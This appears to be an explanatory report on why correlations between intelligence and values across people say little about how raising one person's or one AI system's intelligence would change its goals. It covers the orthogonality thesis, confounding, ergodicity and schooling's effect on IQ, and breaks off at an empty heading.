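# Population Correlations Versus the Effect of Raising One Mind's Intelligence

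## What do correlations between intelligence and morality leave unanswered?

Psychologists have compared people's intelligence with their morality since at least 1941, where the research review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) begins its history. They usually give many people an ability test and a measure of morality, once each, and calculate how closely the two scores are related. This cross-sectional correlation can show whether more intelligent people hold different values from less intelligent people. It cannot by itself show how becoming more intelligent would affect one person's values, because people who differ in intelligence also differ in upbringing, schooling, income and much else.

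The individual effect of raising a person's intelligence on their values is the difference between their values after the change and what they would have been without it. Much of the current interest in such effects comes from artificial intelligence. Companies keep making AI systems more capable, and it would be useful to know whether this changes the systems' goals. Some people have tried to infer the answer from correlations between intelligence and morality in humans.

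### Intelligence, values and goals

In people, intelligence is general ability at reasoning and learning, which cognitive tests measure and often summarise as an IQ. *Intelligence and Moral Development* notes that psychologists have never settled on one definition. In 1996, however, an American Psychological Association task force described it as the ability to understand complex ideas, learn from experience, adapt to one's surroundings and overcome obstacles by thinking. For AI systems, people usually speak of capability, meaning how well a system performs across tasks. There is no good reason to assume that capability and IQ are the same quantity.

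An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake. People easily confuse them with moral knowledge, stated opinions and behaviour, which are all easier to measure. A con artist may know exactly what his neighbours think is wrong, say he agrees with them, and obey the law for years to avoid prison, yet care only about himself.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with another goal. If a man takes a second job to pay for his daughter's medical treatment, her health is the final goal and the wage is instrumental. If he became more intelligent, he might find a charity that covers the treatment and quit the job, though his final goal would be the same. So when someone becomes more intelligent and starts to act differently, that alone is weak evidence that their values have changed.

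### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim about how intelligence and final goals relate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claimed that, among possible agents, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on one island.

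Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and leaves out anything else that full rationality might require. He takes an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, which is enough for Bostrom's thesis.

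Bostrom also allows exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. The thesis concerns only what is logically possible. In a footnote, he adds that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, explains that the thesis claims only that at least one possible agent has the goal in question. The claim need not hold for every agent design or every way of building one. A stronger form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, so a mind that wants paperclips would face no difficulty beyond working out how to get more of them.

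Neither form predicts a zero correlation between intelligence and goals among existing agents. People of any height can have any first language, but native speakers of Dutch are taller on average than native speakers of Indonesian. Learning Dutch would not make an Indonesian taller. Human beings are also a very narrow sample of possible minds. Bostrom describes them as a tight cluster in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. A correlation among humans, whatever its sign, neither refutes nor confirms the thesis.

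The orthogonality thesis also doesn't help much in predicting how raising one mind's intelligence would affect its goals. Even if every combination of intelligence and goal is possible, most ways of making a given agent more intelligent might still shift its final goals. Separate arguments and evidence are needed to determine whether they would.

### What researchers find when they compare people

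The human correlations point in different directions, and the direction depends a good deal on what researchers choose to measure.

*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies in which Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates measured moral values by questionnaire. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on six intuitive concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first study, 802 people in the United Kingdom answered questions about these concerns, and about two weeks later 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second, for which the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance, 857 other people completed the questionnaire and tests in one sitting. In both samples, people with higher ability scores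 endorsed all six foundations less strongly. The associations were modest, and the pattern was the same for men and women.

The evidence is mixed on whether more intelligent people care less about others. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that among more than 15,000 Australian adults, the more intelligent were more likely to endorse benevolence and universalism, and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. In the moral foundations data, respect for tradition and authority also falls with intelligence, but so does concern for other people. The questionnaires may explain some of this difference, because a person who avoids strong answers on every item will score low on all six moral foundations, whatever she cares about.

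Another approach is to ask people for moral judgments. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, gave 675 people dilemmas of the trolley type, in which one can sacrifice one person to save several. An influential theory, the dual-process model, attributes the choice to save the larger number to slow and deliberate reasoning, so one might expect better reasoners to favour it. Two groups of Belgian undergraduates solved as many of 45 logic problems as they could in 12 minutes, and a group of North Americans took a ten-item vocabulary test. Over the three studies together, the correlation between ability and approval of the sacrifice was r = –.02, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or –1 a perfect one. In a Bayesian analysis, the absence of a relation came out 7.2 times as credible as the positive relation the researchers had expected. (Other starting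 assumptions gave anything from 2.73 to 199.5.)

This null result looks fairly solid for sacrificial dilemmas but probably shouldn't be generalized much beyond them. The dilemmas are hypothetical, and undergraduates probably vary less in ability than the general public, which would shrink any correlation. Bostyn and colleagues also warn that other kinds of moral reasoning, such as impartial concern for strangers, might still be related to intelligence.

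Crime figures are more favorable to intelligent people. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, reports a study in which IQ at age three correlated with registered crime at –.25, and IQ at later ages correlated at around –.20. Correlations can be weaker when researchers ask people about their offences instead of checking records. Among 257 high-school students in San Diego, the correlation was –.08 for minor offences and –.16 for serious ones such as robbery and car theft.

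The pattern also holds in much larger samples. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* reports that, among Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975, the average ability score was 5.2 for those with no conviction for violence and 3.8 for those with one. In the subsample of full brothers, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations. Joseph Schwartz and colleagues compared the military IQ tests of more than 20,000 Finnish men with their criminal records between the ages of 15 and 21. According to the summary in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the odds of offending fell almost in a straight line as IQ rose. Higher ability is also correlated with good deeds. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* describes a study in which a man one standard deviation higher in ability was 40 percent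 more likely to have donated to charity.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether low IQ is linked to delinquency because clever offenders escape the police. Among 13-year-olds, they found no significant difference in IQ between delinquents with a police record and those without one, and both groups had lower average IQs than the other children. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, a study of boys of the same age, found that the link remained after statistical adjustment for race, class and motivation during the test. Its findings fitted best with low IQ leading to delinquency.

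Even if this causal reading is right, a drop in crime is a change in behaviour and may not reflect greater concern for others. A boy who does well at school has more to lose from an arrest and more ways of getting what he wants, so he may steal less than his classmate without caring any more about the people he might steal from.

### From crime figures to machines

In online debates about AI risk, people have used the crime figures as evidence about machines. They argue that higher IQ in humans goes with less violence and antisocial conduct, and that anyone who expects a highly intelligent machine to be dangerous should take this into account. One opponent replied that the giant Apollo rockets blew up less often than the small ones start-ups build, but nobody would infer that a hastily assembled rocket a hundred times larger than a Saturn V would be safer still.

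The reply was that the rocket correlation arises because large rockets cost more to lose, so their builders spend more on testing them. Nobody tests more intelligent brains more carefully than less intelligent ones. On this view, someone who thinks that a machine's intelligence is no guide to its goals needs to explain why humans seem to be different.

The demand for an explanation seems fair, but the extrapolation needs one too. Engineers know what produces the rocket correlation and can see that the cause would be absent in the enormous rocket, so the correlation is useless for predicting that rocket's fate. The correlation between intelligence and crime has several possible causes, including better pay, closer ties to school and the ability to solve a problem without breaking the law. None of these requires that intelligence changed anybody's values, and most have no obvious counterpart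 in a machine. Without knowing which causes are at work, nobody can tell whether the correlation would hold for a mind far outside the human range, or for one person whose intelligence rose while her circumstances stayed the same. The reply also treats the human correlation as a problem for the orthogonality thesis, but it would be one only if the thesis had predicted no correlation.

### Do people expect a smarter machine to be a better one?

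People with no stake in these debates seem to readily infer morality from intelligence. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total to test whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In one study, participants read about either a man or an AI system whose intelligence experts had rated as extremely high or very low. Participants expected the highly intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was the man or the machine.

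Other studies in the series come closer to the question of what happens when one mind becomes more intelligent. In their scenarios, an agent goes from very low to superhuman intelligence, either Tom, who takes a pill, or OmegaAI, which improves after a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants rated the agent's morality before and after the change on a seven-point scale. The ratings rose, and the rise was 0.89 points greater for OmegaAI than for Tom.

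Part of this could be sensible, since a more intelligent agent may well understand moral norms better. Myers and Everett separated moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgment) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In the last study, 365 people marked on a slider how much a boost in intelligence would change each quality. On average, they expected competence to rise by 1.25 standard deviations for both the AI and the man. The expected rise in motivation was smaller but still large, at 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for the man. Participants also expected the boosted AI to be more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

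These findings are about what people believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. Participants may still accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, because someone can expect most machines to become more moral as they become more intelligent and still think a brilliant, malevolent one is possible. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. Participants may have assumed such training, which would make their inference from intelligence to morality less naive, although the stories mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence.

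The studies are also limited because their participants were mainly British and judged short written descriptions instead of dealing with an actual system. In one pilot study, in the supplement to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, even readers of the high-intelligence description did not expect the AI to be more moral than a human. The expectation may also depend on where the extra intelligence comes from. Myers and Everett cite an experiment by Koverola and colleagues (2022) in which people saw humans who had gained superhuman abilities through neurotechnology as less moral.

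## Why can a correlation across people differ from the effect on one person?

Even if coffee made everyone who drank it more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and low moods, the heaviest coffee drinkers could still be the least neurotic people in the population. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom et al., 2009) uses this invented example to explain why differences between people are a poor guide to what happens within one person.

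Suppose Joe usually drinks one cup a day and scores 30 on a neuroticism scale, Jane drinks three cups and scores 20, and John drinks five and scores 10. For each of them, an extra cup adds 2 points. A researcher who surveyed the three on an ordinary day would find that neuroticism is 5 points lower for each additional cup, and might advise Joe to drink as much as John. If Joe followed this advice, his score would rise from 30 to 38.

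A correlation across people can easily have the opposite sign from the effect on each person. For example, anxious people may drink less coffee because they notice it makes them more anxious. Coffee drinking and anxiety would then be negatively correlated across people, even though coffee increases each person's anxiety. Similarly, more intelligent people might care more about strangers on average, even if any one of them would care slightly less after becoming more intelligent.

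### Splitting the correlation into two parts

A person's score on any one day is their long-run average plus that day's departure from it. A study that measures everyone once mixes the two together. Ellen Hamaker, a methodologist at Utrecht University, separates them in the material that accompanies her paper *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*:

ρ = η_BX η_BY ρ_B + η_WX η_WY ρ_W

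Here X could be intelligence and Y a score for some value, such as concern for strangers. The terms are as follows:

- ρ is the cross-sectional correlation.
- ρ_B is the between-person correlation, i.e. the correlation of people's long-run averages on X and Y.
- ρ_W is the within-person correlation, i.e. how X and Y move together over time as people depart from their own averages.
- η_BX and η_BY are the square roots of the shares of variance in X and Y that come from stable differences between people.
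- η_WX and η_WY are the square roots of the remaining shares, which come from people's departures from their own averages.

Hamaker's equation follows from splitting the covariance of X and Y (how much they vary together, before rescaling to lie between –1 and 1) into the covariance of people's averages plus the covariance of their departures from those averages. The cross terms vanish because each person's departures average to zero. Dividing by the overall standard deviations of X and Y gives the equation.

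Intelligence is quite stable in adults, so suppose that stable differences between people make up 0.9 of its variance, and 0.7 of the variance in the value score. Suppose also that ρ_B is 0.30 and ρ_W is –0.10. Then:

ρ = √0.9 × √0.7 × 0.30 + √0.1 × √0.3 × (–0.10) ≈ 0.238 – 0.017 ≈ 0.22

A researcher who tested everyone once would find a cross-sectional correlation of about +0.22, even though people's value scores tend to be lower when their intelligence scores are above their own average. The within-person correlation, ρ_W, has little effect on this result because each person's intelligence scores vary so little over time. Even if ρ_W were –1, the cross-sectional correlation would still be about +0.06. For a trait as stable as intelligence, researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about the within-person correlation from a one-time survey.

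The two weights in the formula add up to 1 only if stable differences between people make up the same share of the variance in X and Y. Otherwise the cross-sectional correlation can be closer to zero than both the between-person and within-person correlations. In one of Hamaker's examples, stable differences make up 10% of the variance in one variable and 90% in the other. The between-person correlation is 0.50 and the within-person correlation is 0.32, but the cross-sectional correlation is 0.246.

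ρ_W can also differ from the correlation in a typical person. In the same example, X and Y correlate over time at 0.8 in half the people and at 0.2 in the other half, for an average of 0.5. ρ_W is only 0.32 because people with the weaker correlation fluctuate more, so they count for more when researchers pool everyone's departures.

### Individual and average effects

The quantities in Hamaker's formula are all correlations, not effects. To define an effect, statisticians compare two potential outcomes for the same person. Let V(1) be Ann's values if some treatment makes her more intelligent, and V(0) her values at the same moment if she doesn't get the treatment. The individual effect is V(1) − V(0). Nobody can observe it directly, because Ann can't both get the treatment and go without it. Comparing Ann's values before and after the treatment is a reasonable substitute only if nothing else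 would have changed them in the meantime.

The average effect is the mean of V(1) − V(0) across the population. Researchers can estimate it without observing both outcomes for anyone. If they assign the treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups would have had about the same average outcome without it, so any sizeable gap afterwards is probably due to the treatment.

People don't receive their intelligence at random. When researchers compare a more intelligent group with a less intelligent one, the gap in average values has two parts:

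gap = (average effect of the extra intelligence on the first group) + (gap that would have existed without the extra intelligence)

The second part is confounding. It can have either sign, and it can be larger than the first.

### When upbringing shapes both

In the simplest confounded case, intelligence does nothing at all to values. Let U stand for the quality of someone's upbringing, and suppose that it correlates at 0.5 with intelligence. Let values depend on upbringing and chance:

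values = 0.6U + 0.8e

All the variables are standardised (each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and e is noise unrelated to upbringing or intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and values is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so people one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence score, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above the mean on values. But intelligence does not appear in the equation for values, so a drug that made someone more intelligent would change neither her upbringing nor her values.

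A correlation of 0.30 is larger than any of the correlations between IQ and offending described earlier. Moderate confounding could therefore produce correlations as large as those even if IQ had no effect on offending. This doesn't show that confounding produced the observed ones.

Statistical adjustment is the usual remedy, and it would work perfectly in this example if researchers could measure upbringing perfectly, because intelligence and values are unrelated among people with identical upbringings. In practice, researchers have to rely on imperfect measures such as parental income or a questionnaire about childhood. If half the variance in their measure is noise, the correlation between intelligence and values is still about 0.18 after adjustment. So when a link remains after adjustment for social class, as the link between low IQ and delinquency did, part of it may still come from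 upbringing. Comparing siblings accounts for whatever they share, but not for friends, illnesses or teachers that only one of them had. Comparisons between AI models have a similar problem, because developers who make more capable models also tend to train them differently in other ways.

### When effects differ between people

An average effect of zero can also come from individual effects that cancel out. Suppose a treatment makes people more intelligent, and this raises concern for strangers by 0.2 standard deviations in half the population and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average effect is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (–0.2) = 0. A flawless randomised experiment would find no difference in average concern between treated and untreated people, even though the treatment had changed the values of everyone who received it.

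The one clue would be a wider spread of scores in the treated group. But if the shifts are unrelated to where people started, the standard deviation would rise only from 1 to about 1.02. An experimenter would need something like 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

Individual effects would be much easier to study if something measurable, such as age or religion, predicted who shifts in which direction, because researchers could then compare the subgroups. With a reversible treatment, they could also give and withhold it many times in random order to estimate its effect on a single person. Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in Daily Life*, discuss adding small randomised interventions to studies that follow people from day to day, and examine when the resulting effects translate into differences between people. Such designs could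 work for a short-acting drug but not for ten years of schooling, which nobody can undo.

### Ergodicity

The psychologist Peter Molenaar has studied when findings about a population also describe each of its members over time. The condition he uses is ergodicity, which *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) traces to statistical mechanics in physics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if measuring one person a very large number of times gives the same results as measuring a very large number of people.

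Borsboom and colleagues give ergodicity two requirements. The first is stationarity, meaning that each person's statistical characteristics, such as their average level, stay constant over time. The second is homogeneity, meaning that the same dynamical laws govern everyone's changes, so any person could stand in for any other. In *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) give a strict version that requires the variables' variances and covariances to be identical for every person at every time point. They point out that nobody can fully test this, because it would mean observing the same person at the same moment more than once.

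Intelligence does not meet these requirements. Borsboom and colleagues repeat another researcher's example that if IQ scores were ergodic and 20 percent of people scored above 115, then every person would score above 115 on 20 percent of occasions. In reality, some people nearly always score above 115 and others never do. Ergodicity fails when there are stable differences between people, and also when people develop, because their averages then change. Any treatment that lastingly raises someone's intelligence violates stationarity by definition.

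A correlation across people sometimes matches the correlation within one person. Von Oertzen and colleagues treat ergodicity as a matter of degree, and in their first example it roughly holds. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller also tends to get heavier. The two correlations disagree for typing, where fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones but anyone who types faster than usual makes more. The disagreement largely goes away if researchers compare typists of equal skill, because we would no longer expect the faster ones to be more accurate. Something similar might be possible for intelligence and values if researchers knew which stable differences between people to hold constant.

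### Why following one person over time isn't enough

Psychologists can rule out some explanations for a correlation by following individuals and calculating within-person correlations. An adult's upbringing is the same on every occasion, so it can't explain why her intelligence score and her values rise and fall together. In the example above, where upbringing accounts for the whole correlation of 0.30, the within-person correlation would correctly be zero.

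But other influences vary from day to day. A woman who sleeps badly may do worse on a reasoning test and also have less patience with other people. Her test scores and her kindness would then be correlated over time, although a pill that improved only her reasoning would not make her kinder. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, conclude that the distinction between within-person and between-person relations is informative but not decisive for claims about causes. They argue that within-person data are not sufficient, because confounders can change over time, and not necessary, because an experiment that assigns different people to different treatments can reveal an average effect.

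Even if a correlation is the same across people as within each person over time, as ergodicity requires, it doesn't show that one trait affects the other. In a population of interchangeable people whose test scores and kindness both depended on last night's sleep, the two correlations would match, but intelligence would still have no effect on kindness.

Short-term fluctuations may also be the wrong thing to study. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) describes a disagreement over how to analyse repeated surveys. Defenders of the older method, which does not separate stable differences from temporary ones, object that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences. They seem to have a point about intelligence. A person who scores 3 points above her average one day has probably slept well or guessed luckily. A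 lasting gain of 15 points might affect which books she reads, which job she gets and whom she meets, which could change her values over several years.

### How far do the correlations diverge in real data?

The examples so far are mostly invented and show only what is possible. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) examines how large the difference is in practice. It uses six existing datasets in which researchers had measured the same people many times. It compares correlations calculated for each person, across all of that person's readings, with the same correlations calculated for each occasion, across all the people. Five of the datasets consisted mainly of mood and symptom reports, and the sixth of heart measurements. None concerned intelligence or moral values.

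The average correlations within and across people agreed fairly well in four of nine comparisons and disagreed in the other five. The largest gaps came from 78 people who answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Just over half of them had an anxiety or depressive disorder. Depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 across people but only at 0.40 within a person, on average. Unlike in the coffee example, the average correlations within and across people had the same sign in all nine comparisons.

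Fear and avoidance had an average correlation of 0.23 within people in the same sample, but *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that the correlation was absent in some participants and negative in a few, who apparently avoided less when they were more afraid. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives a similar example. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but in a study that followed 30 individuals, the link between mood and cortisol over time differed greatly from person to person.

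Fisher and colleagues' main evidence was that the standard deviation of the correlations was between 2.09 and 4 times as large when they calculated one correlation per person as when they calculated one per occasion. They took this as a sign that researchers in medicine and the social sciences may overestimate how accurately group results describe individuals.

Hamaker and Ryan (2019), in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, welcomed the study but disputed this use of the spreads. The objection in their title is serious. A correlation calculated from 78 people differs from one occasion to the next partly by chance, and a standard error measures that kind of variation, which shrinks as samples grow. With a hundred times as many participants, the spread across occasions would probably have been around a tenth as large, and the ratio about ten times as large,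 even if the participants differed from one another just as much as before. Fisher and his co-authors responded in *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*, whose subtitle describes the issue as "temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates" within a sample.

Hamaker and Ryan seem to be right that the ratio does not measure how much people differ, but the spread among individuals is informative without it. After Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one reading to the next, the 78 people's correlations between depressed mood and worry had a standard deviation of 0.21. With about 130 readings per person, chance alone would give roughly 0.08. Most of the variation was therefore probably real, and a single number would have described many of these people badly. We do not know whether the same is true of intelligence and values.

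### Does general intelligence describe one person over time?

This report has so far treated intelligence as a single quantity that can go up or down in one person. The evidence that it is a single quantity comes mainly from comparisons between people. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called the general factor of intelligence, or g.

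Borsboom and colleagues argue that g describes differences between people and that psychologists have no good grounds for treating it as something inside each person. They compare it to the "sportiness" of cars, which distinguishes cars from one another but is not a part that a mechanic could find. They also describe a simulation by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person's behaviour varied over time according to a different structure, with up to four underlying factors. A single factor was still enough to describe the differences between these people, so finding one factor in a population is compatible with almost any structure in the individual.

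In the COGITO study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 came to a laboratory for about 100 daily sessions over an average of 197 days. Von Oertzen and colleagues reanalysed their results on nine tasks covering perceptual speed, episodic memory (memory for particular events or items) and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). The general factor that dominates comparisons between people seemed to explain far less of the variation in one person's results.

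*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reaches a similar conclusion about healthy younger adults. If someone did unusually well on one task on a given day, the researchers could not predict whether she would also do unusually well on the others unless they already knew her personal pattern. The general factor was still present within people, but it was weaker than between them.

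These results concern daily fluctuations in young adults, and more lasting changes could affect a wider range of abilities. A child's memory, vocabulary and reasoning, for example, all improve between five and fifteen. Borsboom and colleagues also concede that one attribute can explain both differences between people and changes within a person. Height explains why some people can reach a high shelf and others can't, and also why a child can reach one this year but couldn't last year. They think there is little evidence that general intelligence works like this. That may be too pessimistic, but it seems unsafe to assume that anything that improves one ability will improve the rest. A drug that speeds up perception and a course that teaches logic could both raise someone's IQ score, but there's no particular reason to expect them to have the same effect on her values.

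### When the inference does work

A correlation across people is a good guide to the average effect of intelligence on values if the people being compared would have had the same values, on average, at equal levels of intelligence. Random assignment makes this likely. Without it, researchers have to find people who are alike in every other respect that matters, and also rule out an effect of values on intelligence. Values could have such an effect, since someone who cares about learning for its own sake will probably study more and may score higher as a result.

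A correlation across people is also good evidence about the effect of raising one person's intelligence only if the change resembles the differences that produced the correlation. Adults differ in intelligence because of their genes, schooling, health and much else, acting over decades. Even an unconfounded estimate of the effects of those differences would be weak evidence about a brain implant, and weaker still about a gain that took someone far outside the normal human range.

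To apply an average effect to one person, researchers must assume either that the effect is much the same in everyone or that they know what it depends on and where this person stands on those factors. Sometimes this is reasonable. They can predict that a child will get heavier as she grows taller without studying her separately, because the mechanism is obvious and common to all children. According to Borsboom and colleagues, correlational and experimental findings support the same hypothesis only where the differences between people result exclusively from the process that operates within each person. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for intelligence and values, and it probably doesn't, because so many other things shape what people care about.

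Correlations across people still provide some evidence about the effect on one person. If raising intelligence made nearly everyone much kinder, more intelligent people would probably be noticeably kinder on average, unless something else had a strong opposite effect. A weak correlation can therefore be evidence against a large, uniform effect. Correlations are much weaker evidence about small effects or effects that vary from person to person.

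### Zero correlations

A zero correlation between intelligence and values across people does not show that raising intelligence has no effect on values, for the same reasons that a positive correlation does not show that it improves them. In *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) imagine a researcher who finds no correlation across people between coffee drinking and nervousness. AKcolleague follows several people for many days and finds that each is more nervous on days with more coffee. Both can be right if people who drink more coffee in the long run are calmer on average, because this difference between people may cancel out the daily pattern within each person.

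Confounding can also cancel an effect. Suppose that a gain of one standard deviation in intelligence raises concern for strangers by 0.3 standard deviations in everybody, but that the kind of upbringing that goes with high intelligence also makes people more competitive:

concern for strangers = 0.3 × intelligence – 0.6U + noise

If U again correlates at 0.5 with intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and concern for strangers is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. Researchers who surveyed a million people would find no correlation, even though making any one of those people more intelligent would make that person care more about strangers.

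The near-zero correlation between reasoning ability and judgments about trolley dilemmas could mean that greater ability has no effect on people's judgments. It could also mean that greater ability makes some people more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save others and makes other people less willing, depending on which moral principles they already held.

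## Do values change when schooling raises ability?

An extra year of education raises a person's IQ by 1 to 5 points, according to the largest review of the evidence. If becoming more intelligent changes people's values, people whom a law kept in school longer should have slightly different values from those who left earlier. But school also teaches children how to behave, gives them new friends and helps them earn more later, so a change in values after more schooling may have little to do with intelligence.

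### How much does schooling raise IQ?

In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets, with more than 600,000 participants. Their main problem was selection, since intelligent children tend to stay in education longer. Simply comparing graduates with early leavers would therefore overstate the effect of schooling, so they included only studies that used one of three designs to deal with selection.

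Some researchers tested people's intelligence in childhood and again in adulthood, and compared adults who had similar childhood scores but different amounts of education. On average, each extra year went with a gain of 1.2 IQ points. This is probably too high, because a childhood test is an imperfect measure of how able someone was when she decided whether to stay in education. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, reanalysed one of the datasets, which covers 6,766 people born in Britain in 1970. The usual method gave 0.87 IQ points per year of higher education. After they corrected for errors in the test at age 10 and for the coarse scoring of a numeracy test at age 34, the estimate fell to 0.42. (The correction depends on how reliable the childhood test was, and plausible assumptions gave anything from 0.32 to 0.51.)

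Changes in schooling laws give cleaner estimates. Norway added two years to compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare the army intelligence test scores of conscripts who had had to stay in school with those of similar conscripts who could have left earlier. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of school. Across all the studies of such reforms, the average gain was 2.1 points. These estimates apply mainly to people who would have left school as soon as the law allowed, and the effect could be different for someone who was always going to university.

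The largest estimates come from studies that use birthday cutoffs for starting school. Two children born a few days apart can be a school year apart, so researchers can compare their scores while allowing for the small difference in age. A year of school raised scores by 5.2 points in these studies. However, the children were about ten on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The gains were also larger on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

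In the other two designs, at least part of the gain seems to last. Among the studies that adjusted for childhood scores, the estimated benefit of a year of education fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. The studies of legal reforms showed no significant decline with age.

Genetic evidence points to an effect of similar size. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that an extra year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, using genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a substitute for random assignment. This method works only if the variants affect intelligence solely through schooling. That is doubtful, because some of them probably make people more intelligent first and keep them in school as a result, so the legal reforms are better evidence.

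### General intelligence or particular skills?

A higher IQ score could mean that schooling has improved something general, or that it has taught pupils several skills that IQ tests include. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this question in 1,091 people born in 1936, most of them living around Edinburgh. Nearly all had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and they took ten more at about 70.

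The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised the general factor, g, which in turn raised the scores on every test. The second added direct effects on some of the tests. In the third, which fitted the data best, education had no effect on g, only direct effects on particular tests. Education had direct links with seven of the ten tests, including tests of verbal memory and reasoning. The other three all measured how much people could hold in mind for a short time.

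This is suggestive, but it comes from one group of people tested more than 50 years after most of them left school. In one check, where the researchers adjusted each later test for the score at age 11, the best model was only slightly better than the one that combined both kinds of effect.

Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, came to a more favourable conclusion about schooling's effect on general intelligence (g). They used the grade differences among 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 to separate the effect of schooling from that of age. A year of school added 0.22 standard deviations to tests of acquired knowledge, and 0.14 to both reasoning and working memory. It also raised a g score combining the tests by about 0.14.

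The two results may be compatible, because a score for g is a weighted average of separate test scores and would rise if schooling improved several of those skills independently. Unlike Ritchie and colleagues, Judd and colleagues did not compare that explanation with an effect on g itself. But their finding on working memory is some reason to think that schooling does more than teach facts, at least while children are still at school. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that this could happen because lessons may give pupils better strategies for remembering and reasoning, and because they demand more of both than most of the things a child would otherwise be doing.

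If schooling mostly improves particular skills, it could raise IQ without changing values, and we would still not know whether improving someone's general reasoning changes their values.

### How large a change in values should we expect?

The effect of an extra year of school on some value, such as concern for strangers, has two parts:

change in values = (gain in intelligence × effect of intelligence on values) + everything else that school does

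Studies of schooling estimate the left-hand side of the equation. We also know roughly how much schooling raises intelligence, but we can't solve the equation because we don't know the effect of intelligence on values or the size of the last term. We can still put in a generous guess for the effect of intelligence and see how much of the change in values it could explain.

Suppose intelligence and a value correlate at 0.3 across people, and the whole correlation is due to intelligence affecting the value. Someone who gained one standard deviation in intelligence (15 IQ points) would move by 0.3 standard deviations on the value. One extra IQ point would move her by 0.3 ÷ 15 = 0.02 standard deviations, and five points by 0.10.

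| How researchers estimated the gain | IQ points per extra year | Expected change in values (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for childhood scores, corrected for measurement error (Eriksson and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Adjusting for childhood scores (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Changes in the law (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Birthday cutoffs (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) | 5.2 | 0.10 |

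These changes are small. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, and about 40,000 in each for a difference of 0.02.

If a year of schooling changes values by much more than this yardstick, something other than intelligence is probably responsible. The yardstick isn't a strict upper limit, because confounding can make a correlation understate the effect, but 0.3 is already larger than the correlations between IQ and crime. A smaller change is only weak evidence about the cause, because lessons about right and wrong could also have small effects.

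### Do students' moral attitudes change at university?

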